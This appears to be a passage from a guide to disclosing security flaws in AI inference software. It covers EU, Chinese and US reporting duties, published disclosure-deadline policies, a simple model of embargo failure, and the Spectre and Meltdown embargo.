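|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The manufacturer, the product and, if known, the EU countries where it is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a remedy is available | A full description, the severity and impact, and details of the fix |

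Under the regulation, the third deadline falls 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure", though the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page mentions only a "corrective measure". Read literally, the regulation may require a manufacturer that publishes a workaround to submit its final report before it has finished the patch.

Severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets someone put malicious code into a product, have the same first two deadlines. The final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

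Manufacturers file each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the CSIRT may do so.

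One objection to the platform is that it holds a single list of products that attackers can currently break into. The law reduces this risk by leaving out flaws that nobody has exploited and by asking for only general information before a remedy exists. A CSIRT can also delay sharing a report for security reasons, such as when the parties are still coordinating disclosure. These limits seem sensible, but they depend on the platform staying secure.

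The reporting duty covers products sold before the law applied. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it also covers products that their manufacturers no longer support. It doesn't cover attacks that the manufacturer knew about before 11 September 2026.

Little is known yet about how authorities will enforce these deadlines. The provisions on fines are not among those that apply early, so authorities apparently can't impose fines under the CRA until December 2027. Even then, small companies won't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

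### Manufacturer, steward or neither

The reporting duty currently falls only on manufacturers, not on "all entities" as stated on NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. Many people who build a serving stack are not manufacturers under the law. Some organisations are instead open-source software stewards, which provide sustained support for a free project without selling it and have lighter duties.

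| Party | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who contributes code to an engine | Neither | Has no control over releases |
| A volunteer who publishes an engine for free | Neither | Doesn't supply it commercially |
| A foundation that hosts and governs an engine | Steward | Supports software that others use commercially |
| A company that sells an application containing an engine | Manufacturer | Answers for the whole application |
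| A company that gives away an engine to make money from other products | Probably manufacturer | The law can treat this as commercial supply |
| A model hub | Neither, for files it only hosts | Hosting alone is not commercial supply |
| A company that offers a model only over the internet | Usually neither | Users don't install the software |
| An operator running an engine for its own staff | Neither | Doesn't supply the software to anyone |

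The Linux Foundation, which governs safetensors, looks like a steward. Nvidia is probably a manufacturer of Triton even though the code is open, because it profits from related products. Orrick explains that a company offering both free and paid versions of an open-source engine is a steward for the free version and a manufacturer for the paid one.

It is less clear whether the law covers model developers, because it applies to software and a file of weights is mostly numbers. A chat template is a program, but a developer who gives it away and earns nothing from it is probably not covered. A developer that uses free weights to attract customers to a paid service has a weaker case for being exempt. People who make derivative models can become manufacturers by substantially modifying a product, but only if they supply the result commercially, so a hobbyist who uploads a quantized copy has no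 reporting duty.

Online services can be partly covered. If a downloaded application needs its maker's server to perform one of its functions, the server software counts as part of the product. The NIS 2 Directive, another EU law, covers larger cloud providers.

Stewards will have to adopt a security policy and cooperate with authorities. If they take part in a project's development, they will also have to report actively exploited flaws. The current edition of ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 11 December 2027 as the starting date for their deadlines. The August edition listed the deadlines without a starting date. Stewards cannot be fined under the CRA.

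### Flaws in somebody else's component

When attackers exploit a flaw in an engine, every manufacturer whose product contains the engine must report the flaw, unless it can't be exploited in that product. The engine's maintainers must also report it if they supply the engine commercially. For a flaw in llama.cpp, the authorities could therefore receive many reports from product makers and none from the volunteers who can fix the engine.

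From December 2027, those volunteers will have more legal support. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, exploited or not, will have to tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it will also have to share the code. The Commission's FAQ describes the duty to tell the maintainer in the present tense, but under the regulation's timetable that duty has not started.

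This could help projects that are short of people to write patches. But a volunteer could also receive the same report from dozens of companies, each with a slightly different fix. The law doesn't require manufacturers to agree on one patch first or volunteers to respond.

Manufacturers will also have to keep a list of their products' main components, but they need not show it to users. Finders will therefore still need to search for many of the affected products themselves.

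### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, but many of the engines that run them have maintainers outside China. Chinese law can therefore affect the disclosure of a flaw in an American or European project.

China's Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. Companies that provide network products, including software, must report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and the affected versions. If the flaw is in a component from another provider, the company must also notify that provider immediately.

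The rules also bar finders in China from giving unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. An engineer at Alibaba who finds a flaw in vLLM can apparently report it to vLLM's maintainers, but not to CERT/CC or to a foreign company whose product contains vLLM. Finders in China therefore have fewer people to contact if the maintainers don't reply.

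A European who reports a flaw in Alibaba's own software should expect the Chinese government to know about it within two days. Outside analysts have argued that China's intelligence agencies can see such reports, but this is hard to confirm. The Chinese ministry that receives them gets a technical description of the flaw at a stage when the EU would not require a report, so the risk from a leak or misuse is greater.

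Most of what outsiders know about enforcement comes from one case. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. Chinese media reported the next month that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well. Companies therefore have reason to take the rule seriously, but we can't tell from one case how often the ministry penalises late reports.

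### Incident duties on model developers

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are classed as having systemic risk by default.

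The Act exempts many open-weight developers from some documentation duties, but not those whose models have systemic risk. Developers of the largest open-weight models therefore have the same duty to report incidents as developers of closed ones. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 promise a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

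These rules work less well for weights that people run on their own machines. A developer can monitor its own service, but it can't see what happens on a law firm's server and may learn of an incident only if someone reports it. Longpre and colleagues also cite Article 73 of the AI Act as an example of mandatory incident reporting. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools, and doesn't create a general duty to report bugs in inference engines.

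California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and makes no exception for open weights. These developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so most engine flaws would be well below the threshold for reporting.

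### What protects the finder

Someone who tests a downloaded model on their own computer faces fairly little legal risk. They don't enter anyone else's system, which is what most hacking laws prohibit, and an open-source licence lets them study and change the engine's code. The licence for the weights is still worth reading, because some developers restrict how the weights may be used.

With a hosted model, the finder also has to accept the company's terms. Longpre and Appel point out that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could cover ordinary testing. They ask companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's testing rules.

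A safe harbour from a model's developer covers only legal claims that the developer itself could bring. It doesn't protect a finder who tries the attack on someone else's server, even if that server runs the developer's model. To estimate how many servers are vulnerable, a finder can count those that openly display an affected version or ask operators for permission to test, but should not try the attack without that permission.

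A company also can't promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that researchers could face criminal and civil liability in some EU countries. The CRA only encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecution and an exemption from civil liability. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the department can change that policy.

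A company can't give a finder permission to keep child sexual abuse material either. Of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. A finder who comes across it shouldn't save it as evidence or send it to the developer.

The CRA also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA without taking on new obligations or greater liability. These provisions apply from December 2027, although ENISA planned to open voluntary reporting on its platform sooner. The CSIRT must pass the report to the manufacturer if attackers are using the flaw. It doesn't have to for other flaws, so the finder should contact the maintainers as well.

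### One exploited flaw, several clocks

Suppose a researcher in Germany is helping a hospital after a cyberattack. On Monday 11 January 2027, the researcher finds that the attacker used a flaw in a free inference engine maintained by volunteers. A US company sells an application in the EU that contains the engine. The company's only presence in the EU is an authorised representative in Ireland. A Chinese developer combines the engine with its own open-weight model and sells the package only in China.

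With the hospital's permission, the researcher sends the evidence to the volunteers and both companies at 10:00 German time. By 15:00 the US company has confirmed that attackers could use the flaw against its application. On Thursday it tells customers to turn off the affected feature while it works on a patch.

| Party | What it must do | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Tell the engine's maintainers | Immediately |
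| US company | Send an early warning | Tuesday 12 January, 15:00 |
| Chinese developer | Report to the ministry in China | Wednesday 13 January |
| US company | Send the full notification | Thursday 14 January, 15:00 |
| Hospital | Report to the data protection authority, if the breach puts people's data at risk | Thursday 14 January |
| US company | Send the final report | Thursday 28 January, counting from the workaround |
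| Volunteers and researcher | Nothing under these laws | No deadline |

The US company reports through ENISA's platform to the Irish CSIRT because the company's representative is in Ireland. A cautious company would count the reporting deadline from 10:00, when the evidence arrived, in case the authorities disagree about when the company became aware.

The Chinese developer has no EU deadline under the CRA because it doesn't sell the package there. If it did, it would have to send the same reports as the US company. If it had only published the weights, it probably wouldn't have to report under either country's vulnerability rules, since the flaw is in an engine it doesn't supply. The AI Act and SB 53 would matter only if the break-in had led to much more serious harm and the model was large enough.

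By Wednesday evening, agencies in Ireland, the wider EU and China could know about the flaw before the volunteers have opened the researcher's message. None of these laws requires anyone to warn the other operators who downloaded the engine directly. The US company has to inform its own customers, so the news is likely to spread within days, whatever disclosure deadline the researcher planned. The researcher should therefore start writing the public advisory on Monday.

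## Setting the deadline

Once attackers are using a flaw, events and laws largely set the timetable. For other flaws, the finder normally picks a disclosure deadline and gives it to the maintainers in the first message. The finder publishes the flaw on that date whether or not a fix exists. For years the most common deadline was 90 days. In 2026 several large organizations that find flaws decided that this was too long, because AI models now help other people find the same flaws. Some maintainers stopped keeping minor flaws secret.

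### The policies in force

CERT/CC has the oldest of the current deadlines. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that starting in November 2000, CERT/CC would publish flaws within 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days. It allows exceptions when attackers are using the flaw, when the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or when fixing the flaw requires changing an established standard.

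Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the normal deadline. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met the deadline, gave users another 30 days to install the fix before it published the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November that the team had ended the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

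For now, the new rule gives some vendors more time. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor releases a fix on day 47 and the details come out on day 90, instead of day 77 under the old rule. Vendors who need the full 90 days lose the most, because their users no longer get a month to update.

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company TrendAI to buy flaws from independent finders, gives vendors longer. Its *Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 120 days, or 30 to 90 days if the flaw comes from a faulty earlier patch. The programme can publish after 15 business days if the vendor never answers. According to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026), it reported a flaw to llama.cpp on 22 May with a deadline of 19 September, 120 days later. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, also sets 120 days.

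Two other groups allow much less time. The linux-distros mailing list warns the security teams of Linux distributions, such as Debian and Ubuntu, shortly before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. CPANSec (2026), the security group for Perl's main package collection, CPAN, cut its default from 28 days to 14 in April.

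OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maintainer doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. Anthropic does set fixed periods, and shorter ones apply to flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| Who | Time before publication | Position in 2026 |
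|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Same period as in 2000 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 (February 2027) and 30 (January 2028) | Dropped the extra 30 days in November |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Still 120 days in September |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Policy revised in March |
| Openwall, for linux-distros | 14 days at most | Counts from the warning to distributors |
| CPANSec | 14 days | Cut from 28 in April |
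| OpenAI | No fixed period | Policy dates from September 2025 |
| Anthropic | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Cut from 90 in November, for reports from January 2027 |

The 14 days on linux-distros are not comparable with the longer periods, because a finder should first go to the project that can write the fix and bring in the distributors only when the fix is nearly ready. Openwall (2026) logged 139 reports to its private lists from January to October, including one about a flaw in the gateway LiteLLM that became public after 14.4 days. The median embargo was 6.7 days, slightly shorter than the 7.0 days Openwall (2025) recorded for January to July of the previous year. The number of reports for January to July more than doubled from one year to the next, from 44 to 91.

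The short embargoes did not always hold. In May 2026 a finder asked for five days of secrecy for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, but it became public in about four hours. A week later, another Linux flaw became public within four hours, five days ahead of schedule. A report about two programs that start Linux machines came with a request for a much longer embargo of 90 days. That embargo ended after 58 days with a public message that described the report as "AI slop".

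### What a deadline leaves open

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows exceptions to its main deadlines. If a maintainer is making progress, Anthropic may grant 14 more days. For a pattern that affects many projects, it aims to give every maintainer the information they need before it publishes. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting have a target of seven days, as they do at Project Zero. The 30- and 45-day limits don't apply to unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

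After a patch comes out, Anthropic normally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Silvanovich considers this wait pointless, because attackers can use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Both positions have merit. An inference engine's fix is public code, so a skilled attacker doesn't need the finder's write-up. But a ready-made explanation still helps less capable attackers, and users of a wrapper such as Ollama may not have a corrected version to install yet. Holding back the attack code for a few weeks does defenders little harm, provided the advisory includes the steps they need to take.

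A deadline also puts no pressure on anyone if the finder lets it pass. In mid-2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had overdue reports of high and critical severity, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The leniency is understandable because many maintainers are overloaded, but it is a poor precedent for a company about to impose a much shorter limit.

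A finder can also announce, long before the deadline, that a report exists. Willis (2025) introduced this at Project Zero as a trial. Within about a week of sending a report, the team publishes the vendor or project, the product, the report date and the deadline. The aim was to shorten what Willis calls the upstream patch gap, the delay between a fix in the original project and its inclusion in the products people use. The practice continues under the new policy, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports from as recently as 30 October in its update of 3 November.

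For the serving stack, announcing that a report is open and when it will become public seems a good idea. If the developers of LM Studio know this about a report on llama.cpp, they can keep a few days free for a new release. But the notice must give very little detail. The Zero Day Initiative's entry for llama.cpp also included a severity rating, which showed that the attack was local, needed some action by the user and could only disrupt the program. Anyone familiar with llama.cpp could guess from this that a malformed file makes it crash, and start looking in the code that reads files.

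### Does a deadline produce faster fixes?

The main economic argument for deadlines comes from *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008). In the paper's model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. The vendor tends to release it later than would be best for everyone, because a quick fix costs more and the vendor bears only part of the losses that delay causes users. The public-interest body can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the secret period, because users' losses, and the vendor's share of them, rise sharply once attackers know about the flaw.

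Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose a fix costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 30-day fix costs $120,000 and a 120-day fix costs $30,000. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $16,000 a day while it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses, for example through lost customers, and picks the release date that minimizes its own total cost.

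| Deadline | Vendor releases the patch | Days public without a patch | Total cost to vendor and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 0 | $150,000 |
| 10 days | Day 30 | 20 | $450,000 |

(The total counts the users' losses once, including the quarter that the vendor bears.)

If the deadline is between 30 and 120 days, the vendor releases the patch on the deadline. Shortening the deadline below 30 days doesn't speed up the fix and only exposes users for longer. The best deadline in this example is 60 days, but that depends entirely on the numbers used.

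The example also shows why a deadline that suits Microsoft may not suit a volunteer project. Volunteers lose no customers when users suffer, and often can't hire help. If users' losses affected the maintainers only a ninth as much as they affect the vendor, the maintainers would take 90 days to fix the flaw even if it were public. A 30-day deadline would leave users exposed for 60 days, at a total cost of about $1 million, compared with $130,000 for a 90-day deadline.

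In extensions of their model, Arora and colleagues found that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch. They also found that the secret period should be shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch, although this can leave the remaining users worse off. Many operators of SGLang could protect themselves by closing a network connection, but someone who needs to accept files from strangers has no such easy remedy.

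Evidence from real vendors supports this. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to roughly 40. They also found that open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, and vendors responded faster to more severe flaws.

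The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The data are also more than 15 years old, from before maintainers were receiving hundreds of AI-written reports. The main result concerns flaws that were already public, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of threatening to publish. SGLang's quick repairs after CERT/CC's first two notes do fit the study's result.

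Zero Day Initiative offers more direct evidence about deadlines. It cut its own from 180 days to 120 and says this helped reduce the time vendors took overall. But it has an interest in showing that its policy works, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway.

Vendors got faster at fixing flaws reported by Project Zero. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors fixed 351 of them (93%). Fixes took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Over the whole period, Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft averaged 83.

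Most of these vendors were large companies with security staff, and the figures don't show how much of the effect came from the deadline and how much from better engineering. They still suggest 60 days is realistic for a well-staffed project. Projects with fewer people probably need longer, given the low fix rate on Anthropic's dashboard.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A long secrecy period is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

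Ablon and Bogart (2017) give a much lower number in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They studied more than 200 attack programs for flaws unknown to the vendors, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. The two studies looked at different sets of flaws. A vendor's bug tracker includes many easy ones that several people notice, while the owner of a secret attack has good reason to choose a flaw that others will miss.

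Both estimates predate AI models that can search a whole code base. Anthropic says it now sees more rediscovery. In April 2026, Stanley started a discussion on the oss-security mailing list. In that discussion, Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team reported that several independent groups using language models had found the same flaws during the embargo period. Neither Anthropic nor Lang gives a rate. In one example of rediscovery, Antiproof reported a flaw in SGLang 34 days after Orca had reported it.

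VulnCheck counted 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, about 23% of the 7,349 entries Anthropic listed that day. This share is the best clue to the current rediscovery rate, but it doesn't measure that rate exactly, because someone else may have reported some of these flaws before Anthropic found them. The people who found the duplicates were also presumably well-meaning, and nobody knows how many attackers found the same flaws and kept quiet.

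### The chance that an embargo fails

An embargo can fail because someone outside it discovers the flaw independently or because a party inside it leaks the flaw. Let *a* be the chance of outside discovery on a given day, *n* the number of parties in the embargo, and *e* each party's chance of leaking the flaw that day. When these chances are small, the total risk per day is about *a + ne*.

The embargo then survives one day with a probability of 1 − (*a + ne*), and *T* days with that probability multiplied by itself *T* times. This is very close to exp(−(*a + ne*)*T*), so the chance of failure within *T* days is

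1 − exp(−(*a + ne*)*T*).

Here are the results for eight parties, each with a daily leak rate of 0.0002, under slow and fast rediscovery. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for inference engines.

| Length of embargo | Slow rediscovery (*a* = 0.001) | Fast rediscovery (*a* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 15% |
| 30 days | 7.5% | 29% |
| 60 days | 14% | 50% |
| 90 days | 21% | 65% |

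The older studies fit the slow column better. Android's figure, 20% of flaws rediscovered within 90 days, corresponds to a daily rate of about 0.0025, and RAND's corresponds to less than 0.0002. The fast column assumes that outsiders rediscover 59% of flaws within 90 days. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger would imply a daily rate of about 0.003 if each finding had been open to rediscovery for 90 days, but that period is a guess.

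Telling fewer parties helps more when rediscovery is slow, because most of the risk then comes from leaks. In that case, reducing the number from eight to two lowers the 90-day risk from 21% to 12%. With fast rediscovery, the same reduction only lowers it from 65% to 61%.

Finders can also wait to tell most of the parties. If the two that have to write the fix know about the flaw for all 60 days and the other six know only for the last 14, the risk over the 60 days falls from 14% to just under 10%, assuming slow rediscovery.

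The formula assumes the same risk every day, although leaks are probably more likely near the end, when developers are testing patches and preparing releases. It also counts every outside discovery as a failure, even if the second finder is honest and agrees to keep quiet.

### Who is ready by the deadline

A short embargo is less likely to fail, but it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a flaw affects eight products, and their developers have agreed to release their fixes together. Five fixes will be ready by day 30 and seven by day 90. If the flaw is still secret on day 30, publishing then leaves the users of three products exposed. Waiting until day 90 leaves the users of only one product exposed if the flaw stays secret, but the users of all eight if it becomes public before then.

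With slow rediscovery, the extra 60 days carry a 14% risk of failure, and waiting until day 90 exposes an average of two products, compared with three if the flaw is published on day 30. With fast rediscovery, the risk is 50% and the average is 4.5 products, so publishing on day 30 is better. The two deadlines are equally good when the daily rate of outside discovery is about 0.004. The rough estimate from Anthropic's ledger was 0.003, which is too close to that rate to determine whether 30 or 90 days would be right for this group.

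In one respect, the calculation overstates the risk of waiting. If someone notices a leak, the vendors of the five products with finished fixes can release them the same day. All eight products are at risk only when an attacker finds the flaw and keeps it secret. Parties that finish early should therefore keep their fixes ready to release within hours.

Publication also tends to attract far more attackers than a secret discovery does. But it lets operators turn off the affected feature, and if they can do that easily, the finder has a good reason to publish sooner.

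### The case for short embargoes, or none

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda used to lead security work for the Go programming language. For years he told new colleagues that a vulnerability report deserved more attention than an ordinary bug report, because the finder was offering a rare insight and keeping it confidential. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now, because maintainers and attackers can run a model that finds the same flaws. He says the hard part for both is deciding which results are real.

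This argument is convincing for flaws that a good model finds easily, but an attacker still has to choose where to look. There are far more open-source projects than anyone can search thoroughly, and a public report directs attackers to a specific file.

An attacker may need only a rough idea of a flaw to exploit it, as Madhavapeddy (2026) describes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. He maintains cohttp, a web server library written in the OCaml language, and received a private report of a flaw that let outsiders read files they shouldn't. Knowing only roughly what kind of flaw it was, he asked the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to examine the code. It found several related problems and produced a working attack in under a minute. He then posted a fix publicly for review, and about ten minutes later his own website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack.

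Automated scanners constantly send websites requests like these, and one case isn't enough to show that the public change caused them. But Madhavapeddy's warning seems right, since he has shown that an attack was easy to build. He also cites attacks on the AI tools marimo and Langflow that began nine and 20 hours after their advisories came out.

His evidence concerns public fixes more than private reports. If attackers react within minutes of seeing a fix, maintainers have good reason to keep it hidden until they can release it. A 2024 experiment he cites even supports secrecy. A GPT-4 agent given 15 known vulnerabilities exploited 87% of them when it had the CVE description, but only 7% without it. Models are far stronger now, though a description presumably still saves them work.

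The curl project's maintainers now accept public reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and treat them like ordinary bugs, keeping only more serious flaws secret. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urges other projects to adopt a similar rule. He explains that developers working in secret can't use their public repository, automatic tests or volunteer reviewers, and have to remember who is allowed to know what, so an embargo slows down the repair. Bressers admits that he is speculating about how well handling flaws in public will work.

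curl's rule has a practical difficulty. The finder has to judge the severity before the maintainers have seen the report, and can't make it private again after posting it. In curl's case the risk is probably small, because the project has a long public record of rated flaws to compare with. A young inference engine doesn't. Even Orca at first underrated the flaw in SGLang's scheduler. People who aren't sure how serious a flaw is should report it privately.

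### The case for keeping them

Stanley suggested treating any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and dropping embargoes for all such flaws. He also worried that companies might train models on what people type into their AI services, and so reveal secret flaws to other users. Greg Dahlman replied that the linux-distros list limits embargoes to 14 days, which is much less time than it takes to train a large model.

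Dahlman's stronger objection is that AI-assisted discoveries are not all alike. Someone may find a flaw by running a small model on a home computer, or Anthropic may find it by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He also argues that dropping an embargo doesn't get the fix written any sooner, and that it leaves maintainers with less time overall because they have to put other work aside.

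The company ROI AI made a similar argument later in the thread, saying that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones add pressure and help attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer answered in the discussion Stanley began that secrecy also takes work, which is wasted if an attacker has already used the same tool. In his view, maintainers should refuse embargoes for all flaws found with language models. He added that duplicate reports are a reason to move faster because they show that a flaw is easy to find.

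He is right about duplicates, but his general rule goes too far. It would treat a flaw that one laboratory found at great expense the same as one that turns up in every scan. Public work is also faster only if somebody is available to do it, and many projects can't count on that.

*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), a post on Red Hat's blog, takes the more traditional view that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite AI's speed. Red Hat benefits more from advance warning than a volunteer with no customers does, because it has to prepare corrected packages for its customers. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that distribute inference engines share it.

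Even finders who want faster disclosure see a danger in shortening deadlines too quickly. Silvanovich consulted the vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports. They warned that a sudden cut to the deadline would make flaws public before they had improved their processes. They might also fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones from other finders, or conclude that they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. The reduction to 30 days will therefore take more than a year. An unpaid maintainer who receives a 30-day deadline from Anthropic in January will not have had that long to adapt, although the company promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace.

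### A rule for choosing

Policies differ on whether severity should matter. Silvanovich disregards it because a severe flaw is no more likely than a minor one to be found by someone else. Anthropic gives severe flaws a shorter deadline, whereas curl's maintainers keep only severe flaws secret. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because severity determines how much harm a failed embargo does, and so whether secrecy is worth the work, while the ease of rediscovery determines how long secrecy is likely to last.

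A finder can estimate how easily others could rediscover a flaw by running an inexpensive open-weight model on the affected component several times, without mentioning the flaw. The finder should do this on their own machine because of Stanley's worry about online services. If the model finds the flaw, many other people can too. The flaw is also easy to rediscover if it repeats a published mistake or someone else has already reported it.

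For this purpose, a flaw is serious if it lets an outsider run code, read other people's data or steal secret keys on a common type of installation.

| Situation | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days |
| Serious and easy to rediscover, however many parties it affects | 30 days |
| Serious and hard to rediscover, with one project to fix it | 60 days |
| Serious and hard to rediscover, with several parties that each need their own fix | 90 days |
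| Limited harm | A public report if the project asks for one, otherwise 90 days |

The 60-day and 30-day figures are judgements based on incomplete evidence, and better data on rediscovery could easily change them. Sixty days is slightly longer than vendors took on average in 2021. The 30-day figure is based on the new policies and the calculation that assumes fast rediscovery. Makers of products that only need to include an engine's fix don't count as separate parties here, because they can hear about it in the last two weeks.

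If the maintainers have written a fix and set a release date, the finder should give them up to 14 more days if they ask. If a second person reports the same flaw, the finder should plan to publish within two weeks, or by the original deadline if that is sooner. llama.cpp's maintainers ask for at least 90 days, so a finder who wants to give them only 30 should explain why and send a tested patch with the report.

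SGLang's template flaw would have had a 30-day deadline under this rule, because it was serious and repeated a mistake already made public in llama-cpp-python. The llama.cpp flaw in unloading an idle model affects only servers with that option switched on, so 90 days would be reasonable unless many operators turn out to use the option.

A flaw that affects many projects shouldn't always get a longer deadline. In the ShadowMQ case, each affected server needed its own fix, which would normally justify 90 days. But Meta's fix for Llama Stack had already made the mistake public, so under this rule the other projects would have had only 30 days from when the finder told them.

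## Keeping several parties to one embargo

A finder can ask every project that needs its own fix to join one embargo and release on the same date. This is meant to avoid a repeat of ShadowMQ, where one project's fix exposed the others. Participants may be competitors or strangers, and any of them can end the secrecy for everybody. The best-documented embargoes on this scale concern processors, compilers and web software, but inference engines raise the same problems.

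### Spectre and Meltdown

A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but traces of the work stay in its fast memory. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws let a malicious program use those traces to read secrets from other programs or the operating system. The flaws affected chips from several manufacturers, and chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to provide defences.

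Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported his first findings to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. In early 2018 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked seven companies what had happened next. Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied that Project Zero had set its usual 90-day deadline and had let the chip makers decide whether to tell governments. According to AMD's letter, Google extended the deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January.

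| Who | When they heard |
|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June 2017 |
| Companies that design chips under licence from Arm, some of them Chinese | Within ten days, from Arm |
| Several antivirus makers | Several weeks before publication, from Microsoft |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December 2017 |
| US-CERT, the US government's response team | 3 January 2018, after press reports |
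| CERT/CC, Debian and many smaller cloud companies | When the flaws became public |

Intel told the committee that it had not informed US-CERT earlier because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, which Intel did not attend, senators asked why Chinese companies had known before the American government. Joyce Kim of Arm answered that Arm's first priority had been the customers whose chips were affected. Telling those customers first is defensible, since they had fixes to make and the government did not. The senators' worry has had a firmer basis since China's 48-hour reporting rule took effect in 2021.

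Because CERT/CC was left out of the embargo, its first public note on the flaws advised people to replace their processors, and it soon had to change this to installing updates. With a few weeks' warning, it could have had correct advice ready.

Even the people writing the fixes could not work together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, complained at a conference in August 2018 that Intel had briefed the Linux companies Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical separately and had not let them talk to one another. He said that Oracle heard nothing, and that Intel also left out Debian, so a large share of the world's Linux machines were unprepared.

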